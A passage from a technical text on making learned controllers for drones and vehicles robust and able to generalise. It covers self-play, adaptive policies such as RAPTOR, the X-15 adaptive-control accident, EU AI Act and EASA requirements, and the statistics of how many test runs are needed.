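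Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, which generated 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Although the policy never trained on human driving, it outperformed the best earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

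These benchmark results are much better evidence of generalisation than a test in the training simulator, because other groups built the benchmarks. They also answer a common worry that copies of a policy trained by self-play may develop conventions human drivers do not share. But all the tests were simulated. A recorded driver cannot react to the policy's car, and the results do not cover errors in recognising objects from real cameras.

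Self-play also generates some group effects that training a single car would miss, such as hundreds of cars blocking each other. But it would not have prepared Waymo's fleet for the San Francisco power cut unless the simulator had included unlit traffic lights and a limited number of remote assistants.

### What each method can generate

Every generator varies only the features its designer made variable. Hart and Okhrin's obstacles all move in straight lines at constant speed, so even their most dangerous scenario contains no ship that turns. More training on the same generator cannot add the missing variation, just as training on millions of CoinRun levels did not teach the agent to look for the coin.

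| Method | What controls the difficulty | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random process for a leading car | The designer's choice of volatility | Endless variations of braking and acceleration | Cars that cut in, and anything else outside the process |
| Sampling by collision risk | The share of manoeuvres that end in a collision | Many more near misses | Obstacles that turn or react |
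| ADR | Success at the edge of each range | Wide ranges without manual tuning | Systematic tests of several extremes at once |
| DORAEMON | Average success over the distribution | Wide ranges without separate edge tests | Protection for small regions of hard plants |
| Staged training | An order chosen by the designer | Effects of different kinds, such as backlash | Effects missing from the list |
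| Learned opponent | The opponent's skill and its permitted strength | Damaging sequences that random draws almost never contain | Disturbances that the opponent cannot apply |
| Self-play | The skill of the other copies | Dense interaction between vehicles | Road users who behave unlike any copy |

The methods combine well. For a drone that has to fly in wind, an engineer might use ADR to vary mass and motor strength and a learned opponent to generate the gusts. For a car, self-play could supply the traffic while a random process varies tyre friction. Changing how often training draws the hard cases that the simulator can already produce takes the least effort, so it usually makes sense to start there.

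### Signs that the challenges are wrong

Some challenges have no solution. If a cart's motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on a frictionless slope steeper than 30 degrees. A learned opponent that can set the slope will choose one that steep, and the controller then learns nothing, because every action earns the same bad result. When this happens, the success rate on one group of conditions usually stays near zero however long training continues. An engineer can check whether a planner that knows the disturbances in advance can solve those cases. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* builds a similar check into training by limiting the opponent to conditions in which some policy could reach a set score. Another remedy rewards the opponent for the gap between the controller's result and the best achievable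 one, which is zero when the challenge has no solution.

A policy can also forget easy cases while it practises hard ones, and an average score may hide this. Hart and Okhrin run the same 2,000 scenarios every 20,000 training steps. An engineer who does the same can catch the problem early if they plot success separately for each level of difficulty. If success on the easy levels starts to fall, a simple remedy is to reserve a fixed share of training for the nominal plant.

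Excessive caution is harder to notice, because a cautious controller has few crashes. A car may leave such a large gap that other drivers keep cutting in, or a drone may fly so slowly that its battery runs out before it arrives. The engineer should log speed, gap and control effort on the nominal plant and compare them with those of a policy trained without the extra challenges. If the difference is too large, the engineer should first check the opponent's permitted strength and the reward.

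## Choosing between a fixed policy and one that adapts

Training on many plants can make a policy too cautious, even when they are all realistic. A fixed policy computes its command from the current measurements alone, so two plants that produce the same measurements get the same command, even if they need different ones. An adaptive policy also uses recent measurements and commands, so it can infer which plant it is controlling.

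### Why a fixed policy protects the weakest plant

Suppose a drone is descending at 5 m/s and has to stop before it reaches the ground. If its maximum thrust is $r$ times its weight, full thrust slows it at $(r-1)g$, so it needs a height of

$$\frac{v^2}{2(r-1)g}.$$

This is about 2.5 m for a weak drone with $r=1.5$ and 0.32 m for a strong one with $r=5$. A fixed policy that has to save both must apply full thrust at 2.5 m, about eight times the height the strong drone needs. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) gives this as the general reason that domain randomisation leads to cautious policies, because in a state that is critical for some drones, the policy has to choose the action that saves them. If weak drones are rare or the penalty for crashing is small, average-case training may produce a policy that lets them crash.

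A policy with memory can measure $r$. At a fraction $c$ of full thrust, the drone accelerates upwards at $(cr-1)g$. If half thrust produces an acceleration of $0.25g$, then $r$ must be 2.5, and the drone can delay braking until 0.85 m. A real drone needs more than one such measurement because of noise and motor lag.

Engineers can also supply some of this information directly. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) gives its policy a description of the vehicle's layout. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) uses both approaches on a drone with a moving arm. Joint sensors measure how far the arm extends, and recent measurements and rotor commands show how the drone responds. While the arm moved, the drone hovered with a typical error of 3.2 cm, compared with 15.6 cm for a conventional PID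 controller.

The network's parameters stayed fixed in those flights. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) instead fits a model to flight data and retrains the policy between updates. This can correct errors that no one included in training, but the controller is no longer the one the engineers tested.

### What theory says about memory

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) treat a simulator as a set of $M$ plants, one of which is identical to the real plant. Each training run draws one plant uniformly at random and keeps it for all $H$ steps. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average total reward, and that this policy can use its whole history. They define the simulation-to-reality gap as the reward that the best policy for the real plant would get on that plant, minus the reward that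 the trained policy gets on it.

They also assume that, on every plant, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Apart from a constant factor, the gap is then at most

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The total loss therefore grows roughly as the square root of the run length $H$, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If every pair of plants behaves measurably differently in at least one situation, the total grows only as the cube of $\log H$. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case, because the policy cannot identify the plant it is controlling. Memory can also be necessary for stability, as in the earlier example from Fujinami and colleagues.

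The proof uses a hypothetical policy that experiments, rules out plants and then acts on what it has learned, losing at most $C$ on every plant. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most $C$. No loss can be negative, so its loss on any one of the $M$ plants is at most $MC$. The factor $M$ appears because a low average still allows a large loss on a single plant.

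For continuous control, the result is more an argument for memory than a usable guarantee. With ten plants, $D=10$ and the constant factor set to 1, the bound is uninformative until a run exceeds about 1.7 million steps, or 4.6 hours at 100 commands per second. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. A version for infinitely many plants requires performance to vary smoothly among plants near the real one, and divides part of the bound by the probability that a randomly drawn plant is near the real one. If "near" means that each of ten independent parameters falls within a particular tenth of its range, that probability is $10^{-10}$.

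The assumption that any state can be reached from any other is the most troubling for safety, because it excludes irreversible crashes. Chen and colleagues show that without it the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$. For example, a drone that crashes while learning how strong its motors are cannot use what it learned. The real plant must also stay the same throughout the run, which excludes motor failures in flight.

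### RAPTOR: one policy for ten drones

RAPTOR is a method for training a single adaptive policy to fly many different quadrotors. Eschmann and colleagues first generated 1,000 simulated drones weighing between 20 g and 5 kg, with thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5. They drew a few basic quantities at random and computed the rest from those, which avoids combinations that no real drone would have.

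They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher policy for each drone. Each teacher received its drone's true motor speeds and the outside force on the drone, so it did not have to infer either. All 1,000 training runs succeeded, and together they took about 34 hours on one laptop.

The next stage, distillation, combined the teachers into one student. The student flew each simulated drone while the matching teacher computed its own command at every step, and the program adjusted the student to reduce the difference between their commands. The student received position, orientation, velocity, turning rates and its own previous command, but no information about which drone it was flying. It had only 2,084 parameters and could carry 16 numbers from one step to the next. Distillation took under two hours.

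Eschmann and colleagues tested whether those 16 numbers contained information about the drone by fitting a linear formula that predicted its thrust-to-weight ratio from them. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the ratio, with a typical error of about 0.2. The estimate was quickly roughly right and improved during the flight.

The student flew ten real drones, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. The table gives the main results, with errors as root mean squares.

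| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real drones, figure-eight in 10 s | Error of 0.07–0.19 m, mean 0.11 m |
| Real drones, figure-eight in 5.5 s | Error of 0.17–0.29 m, mean 0.20 m |
| Crazyflie, figure-eight in 5.5 s | Error of 0.19 m, against 0.17 m for a specialist policy |
| Outdoors, wind of 7 m/s with gusts to 10 m/s | No sign of instability at up to 10 m/s over the ground |
| Same model with 1.2 kg of water bottles | Hovered; with 0.6 kg it also followed trajectories |
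| Hard hit from below | Tilted more than 90°, lost height, recovered |
| Mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers | Flew stably and followed a trajectory |
| Simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12 | Stayed in control, with a substantial height error |

The last drone's thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training. When Eschmann and colleagues capped its thrust at a ratio of 5, it tracked very well, so the excess thrust was evidently the problem. Without the cap, the policy generalised well enough to keep the drone stable but lost accuracy, and this was tested only in simulation. The mixed propellers were tested on real hardware and also differed from training, where every drone had four identical motors.

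Several real drones whose velocity measurements bypassed the usual filter slowly oscillated up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the oscillation in simulation by delaying velocity measurements by 10–30 ms. The policy infers thrust largely from how velocity changes after a command, so a late measurement can look like one from a different drone. Correcting the velocity with accelerometer readings greatly reduced the oscillation. An adaptive policy may therefore be more sensitive to timing errors than a fixed one, which makes no estimate that those errors could corrupt.

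A sudden jump in the target's velocity has a similar effect. The policy sees only the drone's position and velocity relative to the target, so the drone appears to have impossibly strong motors. To prevent this, the researchers used moving targets in half of the training runs, but those targets moved smoothly. When the researchers demanded faster figure-eights than some small drones could manage, the drones stayed stable but overshot so much that the figure was barely recognisable. The researchers suspect this happened mainly because the policy lacked information about the path ahead, rather than because it failed to adapt.

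RAPTOR is good evidence that one small policy can fly very different drones almost as accurately as a specialist policy. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the tests with hits, payloads and propeller changes were demonstrations that did not measure a crash rate. RAPTOR also does not compare the student with a memoryless policy trained on the same drones, which would have shown how much the memory contributed.

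*Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that training so many teachers is complex and takes a lot of computation, and that RAPTOR does not explicitly estimate outside forces. The computation seems a minor problem, since a laptop was enough. The lack of an explicit estimate matters more to an engineer who wants to check what the controller has inferred.

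### Why memory did not help the racing policy

Ferede and colleagues tested the same idea on their general racing policy and found no clear benefit. They tried adding either the last one, two or three commands or the last one, two or three states to its inputs. Some versions took these from consecutive steps and others from steps a tenth of a second apart. They also gave the policy the drone's parameters, either exact or with errors of 10% or 20%. Every version received the same amount of training, and each was tested in 1,000 simulated runs.

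The most informative part of this experiment is the policy that was given the true parameters. It does not need to infer anything, so a short memory cannot be the whole explanation. The specialists' scores suggest that the best commands depend appreciably on the drone. On the nominal 3-inch and 5-inch drones, specialists trained without randomisation earned mean rewards of 78.6 and 99.4 in simulation, while the general policy earned 64.7 and 76.8. Information about the drone was therefore useful, but the policy apparently did not learn to use it during training.

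Eschmann and colleagues had a similar difficulty. When they tried to train one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning, it showed no sign of converging, so they used teachers. A teacher gives the student a correct command at every step, whereas a reward only measures how well a whole sequence of commands turned out. Ferede and colleagues themselves suggest longer training, different training settings or another way of representing the parameters.

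Other differences probably contributed. The racing policy already received propeller speeds, while RAPTOR's student did not. The racing policy was also trained on drones with thrust-to-weight ratios from about 4 to 12, so the thrust left over after supporting the drone's weight varied by a factor of less than four, compared with eight in RAPTOR. Even the weakest racing drone had plenty of thrust to spare, and a fixed policy loses less performance in that case.

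High speed does not seem to prevent adaptation. *MAVEN* (2026) describes an agile policy that summarises its recent flight experience. The drone flew the same seven-waypoint course weighing 330, 440 and 550 g, with researchers attaching magnets while it hovered between runs, and it also coped with partial loss of thrust. *VIRAL* (2025) found that humanoid policies with memory consistently beat one that used a single step, and that longer memories helped further. The most likely explanation is therefore that the racing policy was not trained effectively, but engineers should still test whether memory helps on their task before accepting the extra complexity.

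### When the data are uninformative or late

An adaptive controller can learn only from what the plant has done. If the plant is $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$ and the command is $u_t=-0.5x_t$, each deviation shrinks to 0.6 of its previous size both when $a=1.1$ and $b=1$ and when $a=1.35$ and $b=1.5$. No amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two plants, although the gain that removes a deviation in one step is 1.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A small test command would distinguish them but would also disturb the plant.

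Road friction poses the same problem. A car cruising at a steady speed behaves almost the same on dry asphalt and on ice, and the difference shows only when it brakes or turns hard. In the earlier braking example, recognising the ice only when the car began to brake would have been too late.

Inference also takes time, but an unstable plant such as the X-29 may leave little for it. The fixed part of the controller has to keep such a plant within limits while the adaptive part gathers data.

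A controller that adapts fully to a one-second gust has the wrong correction when the gust ends, but one that adapts slowly takes too long to respond to a damaged motor. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) addresses this by classifying the mismatch between predicted and actual motion and choosing the size of each update accordingly, although the classification can also be wrong.

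### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller changes its feedback loop while the loop is running, so it can destabilise a plant that a fixed controller would have kept stable. The best-documented example is the X-15, a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces were powerful in dense air and almost useless at the edge of space. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to deal with this.

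According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 adaptive controller raised its gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a set size. Designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data, and pilots thought the system better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. In a simulator, the aircraft handled acceptably with the system even when its aerodynamics made it unflyable without assistance.

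But the size of an oscillation was an unreliable guide to stability. Electrical noise and pilot commands could resemble oscillation and lower the gain when the aircraft needed it to stay high. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide oscillation and let the gain rise too high. Large commands saturated the electronics and masked the signal that should have reduced the gain. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when pitch commands used all of the surfaces' available speed, none was left for roll. NASA reports that this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

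*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) describes the aircraft's 65th flight, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor began to disturb the electrical system, and it continued to do so for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted in heading and entered a spin. After about half a minute it came out of the spin in an inverted dive, but seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

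The MH-96 adaptive controller was one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident, that ground controllers could probably have saved the flight by aborting it, and that the pilot's main instrument had two easily confused modes. They also conclude that the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

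In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether later theory could have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstructed MH-96 and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, went into a spin and developed the gain oscillation. The simulation differed from the real flight in that the aircraft never recovered from the spin and its planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive.

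Their replacement controller has a baseline designed for many flight conditions, plus an adaptive correction. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the remainder:

$$e_u = e - e_\Delta.$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the aircraft's motion and the desired motion, and $e_\Delta$ is the part due to saturation. Without this correction, a controller can send a larger command to a control surface that is already at its limit. In the simulated failure, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

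Dydek and colleagues conclude that a modern design would have flown all the X-15 missions safely. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only one assumed fault. The actuator model they describe also limits how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, and limits on surface speed were central to the real oscillation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later extended stability guarantees to hard limits on both. Such guarantees still have conditions. For instance, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* guarantees bounded behaviour only if commands change slowly enough.

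In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten consider many adaptive methods infeasible for high-risk aerospace systems because engineers cannot analyse their stability in a form suitable for certification. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, however, the agency planned to use an adaptive controller on the Space Launch System, a large rocket, and that controller borrows concepts from the X-15.

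### Choosing by the speed of change

An engineer needs to estimate how quickly the plant can change, how long the controller takes to infer a change, and how long it has before harm becomes unavoidable. The engineer can estimate the inference time by changing the plant partway through a simulated run, under both gentle and vigorous motion, and timing how long the policy takes to recover its performance.

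An accident becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. For example, if a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.75 is hovering at 2 m and all its motors lose 30% of their thrust, it hits the ground after about 1.2 seconds unless its commands change. Even at full power it can now climb only weakly, so it must apply full power within about 0.76 seconds to stop in time. If adaptation requires a second of inference, ordinary feedback has to prevent the crash, and adaptation can only improve the flight afterwards.

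| How the plant changes | Time before harm | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all, and engineers can measure it | Any | A specialist, with modest randomisation for measurement errors |
| Slowly, as a battery drains or parts wear | Much longer than inference takes | A fixed policy if its caution is affordable; otherwise slow adaptation within set limits |
| Between runs, as with a new payload | Long, if the first movements are gentle and in a safe place | Measure the change and supply it to the policy, or use a policy with memory |
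| Suddenly, and then stays changed | Longer than inference takes | A policy with memory, on top of a fixed controller that keeps every expected plant stable |
| Suddenly, and then stays changed | Shorter than inference takes | A fixed controller designed for the worst case, with lower speeds or larger gaps |
| Back and forth faster than inference can follow, as with gusts | Any | A fixed controller; adaptation would respond to disturbances that have already passed |

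Many machines fit several rows. A delivery drone, for example, has a battery that drains, a payload that changes with each trip, and motors that can fail. A sensible design would measure the payload at take-off, adapt slowly to the battery, and keep enough thrust in reserve for a fixed controller to keep the drone under control for the first second after a motor weakens. If the drone lacks that reserve, lowering its maximum payload is safer than making it adapt faster.

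## Writing the two requirements and testing them

How much thrust a delivery drone should keep in reserve depends on which gusts and motor failures its designers have promised it will survive. Such a promise is useful as a requirement only if a test could show that the drone has broken it. "The drone shall be robust to wind" fails this standard because it doesn't specify how strong the wind can be, so after any crash the manufacturer can say the gust was stronger than anyone had in mind.

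### Five entries

Each requirement needs five entries: the conditions, the quantity to measure, the threshold, the confidence the evidence must reach, and how much nominal performance the designers may give up. The table shows these entries for an imaginary delivery drone.

| Entry | Robustness requirement | Generalisation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Every combination of a load of 0–2 kg, wind of 0–10 m/s, motors at 80–100% of nominal thrust, and a delay of 10–40 ms from sensor to motor | Landing sites in two towns from which the designers took no data, within the same limits on load and wind |
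| Measure | Largest distance from the planned path in a ten-minute flight | Whether the drone lands within 0.5 m of the target and touches nothing else |
| Threshold | 1.5 m | Success at 99% of sites |
| Confidence | 99% that fewer than 0.1% of random combinations break the limit, and no failure in a separate search for bad cases | 95%, from one landing at each of a random sample of sites |
| Permitted loss | Deliveries in still air take at most 5% longer than with a specialist controller | Landings at familiar sites take at most 5% longer than with a controller tuned for them |

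No number of successful runs can prove that the drone stays within the limit for every combination, so the confidence entry states how much evidence the engineers must collect before accepting the controller.

The thresholds should follow from the harm they prevent. If the route planner keeps the drone's path 3 m from buildings, the position estimate can be wrong by 1 m and the drone extends 0.5 m from its centre, then 1.5 m remains for control errors. The required success rate should also depend on the harm a failure causes. A fleet that makes 200,000 deliveries a year and fails at 1% of them has 2,000 failures. That may be tolerable if a failure leaves a parcel in the wrong place, but injuries need a separate and much stricter requirement.

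Without the last entry, a drone that never takes off would satisfy the robustness requirement. Refused flights and abandoned landings should therefore count as failures when conditions are within the declared set. The permitted loss needs a statistical test too. If the true loss is 3% and differences between paired flights have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, engineers need about 56 pairs for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the loss is under 5%.

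### What the EU AI Act requires

Official texts leave most of these entries blank. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article sets no threshold, and a test alone cannot show whether a drone is as resilient as possible. Manufacturers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to do the same for robustness. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

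Article 15 does not mention generalisation, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act does not define robustness. They read Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes of failure and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate attacks. A drone that performs badly in a new town might breach the article, because machine-learning researchers often treat a shift between training and operating conditions as a question of robustness. But Article 15(4) refers to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and a new town is not one of these.

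The obligation has also been postponed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. For aviation, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA is writing the detailed specifications.

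### What EASA asks for

EASA published its most specific objectives in March 2024 in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI. Four of them directly concern robustness and generalisation.

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation |
| LM-14 | Check those bounds on the test data |
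| LM-12 | Verify across the operating domain that small input changes, such as sensor noise, do not change the output much |
| LM-13 | Verify performance in adverse conditions, including rare values, rare combinations, data from outside the training distribution and deliberately misleading inputs |

The objectives treat generalisation and robustness separately, but the glossary makes generalisation part of robustness. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under all foreseeable conditions" and divides it into generalisation and robustness in adverse conditions. It also limits generalisation to unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. EASA therefore treats a flight outside the training conditions as a test of robustness, while the definition given earlier treats it as a test of generalisation. An applicant who uses either word without defining it may be promising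 something quite different from what the regulator expects.

LM-12 also needs care because the glossary defines stability for the network alone, not for the feedback loop. It calls a model $f$ stable if inputs that differ by less than $\delta$ give outputs that differ by less than $\varepsilon$. A network that commands the same thrust whatever the drone is doing meets this definition for any $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, but the drone would crash. The engineer still has to measure the stability margins of the whole loop.

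LM-04 looks like the strongest objective, but theory offers little help in meeting it. For the gap between training error and true error, EASA quotes a bound of the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and $d$ measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit. With $d = 10{,}000$ and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 55 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 1.2 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests bounds from a large test set instead. By a standard inequality, about 23,000 independent test examples bring the uncertainty down to one point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. For a controller, one example is a whole run.

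For now, EASA also excludes models that keep learning in service, which it defines as updating a model's parameters during operation. An adaptive policy with fixed parameters and a memory, like RAPTOR's, therefore appears to remain eligible. A policy that retrains between flights would need a new approval route.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has applied it to real projects. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition under EASA's rules for small aeroplanes, asked applicants to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the paper's first issue. NPA 2025-07, a proposal of November 2025, would go further. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 15. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal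 would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it does not fit a delivery drone that flies without a pilot. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a regulators' conference that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they verify that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties", but the paper does not give a number for either property.

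EASA states objectives and largely leaves the methods to the applicant. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) tries to fill part of this gap by deriving a learned component's operating domain step by step from a description of the whole system's intended use, with collision avoidance as the example. *AMLAS-RL*, the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), adapts an existing procedure for supervised learning so that engineers can build a structured safety argument for a learned policy. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. Engineers using either method must still choose the five entries.

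### How many runs are enough

If a controller fails in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs or more, the chance that $N$ independent runs all succeed is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For testers to keep this chance at or below $\delta$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\left(1/(1-\varepsilon)\right)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the testers need 459 runs. If none fails, they can conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. The table gives other cases, including the number of runs needed if the testers allow one failure.

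| Failure probability below | 95% confidence, no failures | 99% confidence, no failures | 99% confidence, at most one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 64 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 662 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,636 |

The imaginary drone needs 4,603 simulated flights for the random part of its robustness requirement and landings at 299 sites for its generalisation requirement. The testers must fix the number of permitted failures in advance. If they plan 459 runs, see one failure and then extend the series to 662, they have given the controller two chances to pass, and the true confidence is below 99%.

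A test that allows no failures rejects many adequate controllers. A controller that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only about a 10% chance of completing 459 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a controller must fail no more than about once in 9,000 runs. Designers should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the permitted one, or plan a longer test that allows some failures.

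A small number of runs gives a wide interval for the success rate. Bahnam and colleagues' most reliable racing network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 75–95%, even on the generous assumption that the flights were independent and the drone never changed.

Flight testing is impractical for verifying very low failure rates. Large passenger aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that a constant failure rate is no higher than $\lambda$ per hour, a test must run for $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ hours without a failure. At 95% confidence, that is about three billion hours for the passenger aircraft limit. A thousand drones flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete the test.

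*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation, which has no verifiable risk thresholds, with aviation, and cites DO-178, the standard for airborne software, as a cornerstone of the aviation approach. The contrast is fair for whole aircraft, but DO-178 prescribes how developers must specify, trace and check the code, with more rigour required for worse potential failures. It does not measure how often the software fails. Regulators accept this process as evidence because nobody can test for a billion hours. No process with a comparable record exists yet for learned controllers.

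### What a sample represents

A test result holds only for the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose a drone meets strong wind in 1% of test flights, fails in all of them, and rarely fails otherwise. Its failure rate is about 1% in the tests, but about 20% in a coastal town where 20% of flights meet strong wind. More generally, if no condition is more than $k$ times as common in service as in the tests, the failure probability in service is at most $k$ times as high. If a condition occurs in service but never in the tests, no such $k$ exists and the tests give no bound.

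To test a requirement about new sites, engineers also need to count sites rather than flights. Suppose that one site in ten has an overhead wire that the drone never detects. If the testers fly 30 times at each of ten randomly chosen sites, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten has a wire. The record would then show 300 perfect flights, but from a sample of only ten sites. The same reasoning applies to drones from one production batch or flights on a single afternoon.

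An average can hide one bad region, so testers may want to show separately that the failure probability is below 1% for each of ten combinations of load and wind. To have 99% confidence in all ten results together, they can require 99.9% confidence in each. That takes 688 runs without failure per combination, or 6,880 in total.

### Guarantees from the design data

The formula for $N$ assumes that the controller was finished before the runs began. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for robust control in the 2000s, lets engineers design the controller and obtain the guarantee from the same random draws.

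In the one-number plant used earlier, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$ with $u_t = -g x_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $a - g$. If the deviation must shrink by at least 5% per step, and $a$ varies too little for overcorrection to matter, the requirement is $a - g \le 0.95$. The engineer draws 459 plants and picks the smallest gain that works for all of them, which is the largest $a$ in the sample minus 0.95. A new plant breaks the requirement only if its $a$ is larger than every value in the sample. The share of such plants exceeds 1% only if all 459 draws missed the top 1%, and the chance of that is 1%.

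With $d$ adjustable numbers in place of one gain, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta.$$

A design with eight adjustable numbers needs about 1,600 draws for the same 1% and 99%. The engineer needs only independent draws from the distribution of plants, not a formula for it. The standard result requires a convex problem, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Many linear control problems have this form or can be rewritten to have it, but a neural-network policy has thousands of adjustable numbers and no such structure. Later versions of the theory drop the convexity requirement and count how many draws determined the design, but their guarantees are weak when that number is large.

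PAC-Bayes bounds suit learned policies better, and Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton has applied them to robots that must operate in new environments. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Before looking at the training environments, the engineer fixes a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces another distribution, $Q$, and the robot draws its policy from $Q$. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the $N$ environments are independent draws, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

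$$C(Q) \le \hat C(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$C(Q)$ is the expected cost in new environments, $\hat C(Q)$ is the average cost in the training environments, and the KL term measures how far training moved $Q$ from the prior. With 1,000 environments, an average cost of 0.05, a KL term of 20 and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.17. With 100,000 environments and the other values unchanged, it is 0.062.

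This is the kind of bound that LM-04 calls for, and it needs no separate test set. A test set is often worth the extra environments, though. If a finished policy has an average loss of 0.05 in 1,000 fresh environments, a standard inequality gives a bound of about 0.10 at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes is most useful when environments are scarce, for instance when someone has to scan each garden by hand. Both bounds assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the old ones, so neither covers a new kind of town.

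### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary sampling wastes most of its runs on easy flights. Suppose that a drone fails only when a severe gust meets a weak motor, that each occurs in one flight in 1,000, and that they are independent. The failure probability is then one in a million. Importance sampling makes both events common in simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability of a condition in service and $q(\theta)$ is its probability in the simulated tests, the estimate is

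$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}.$$

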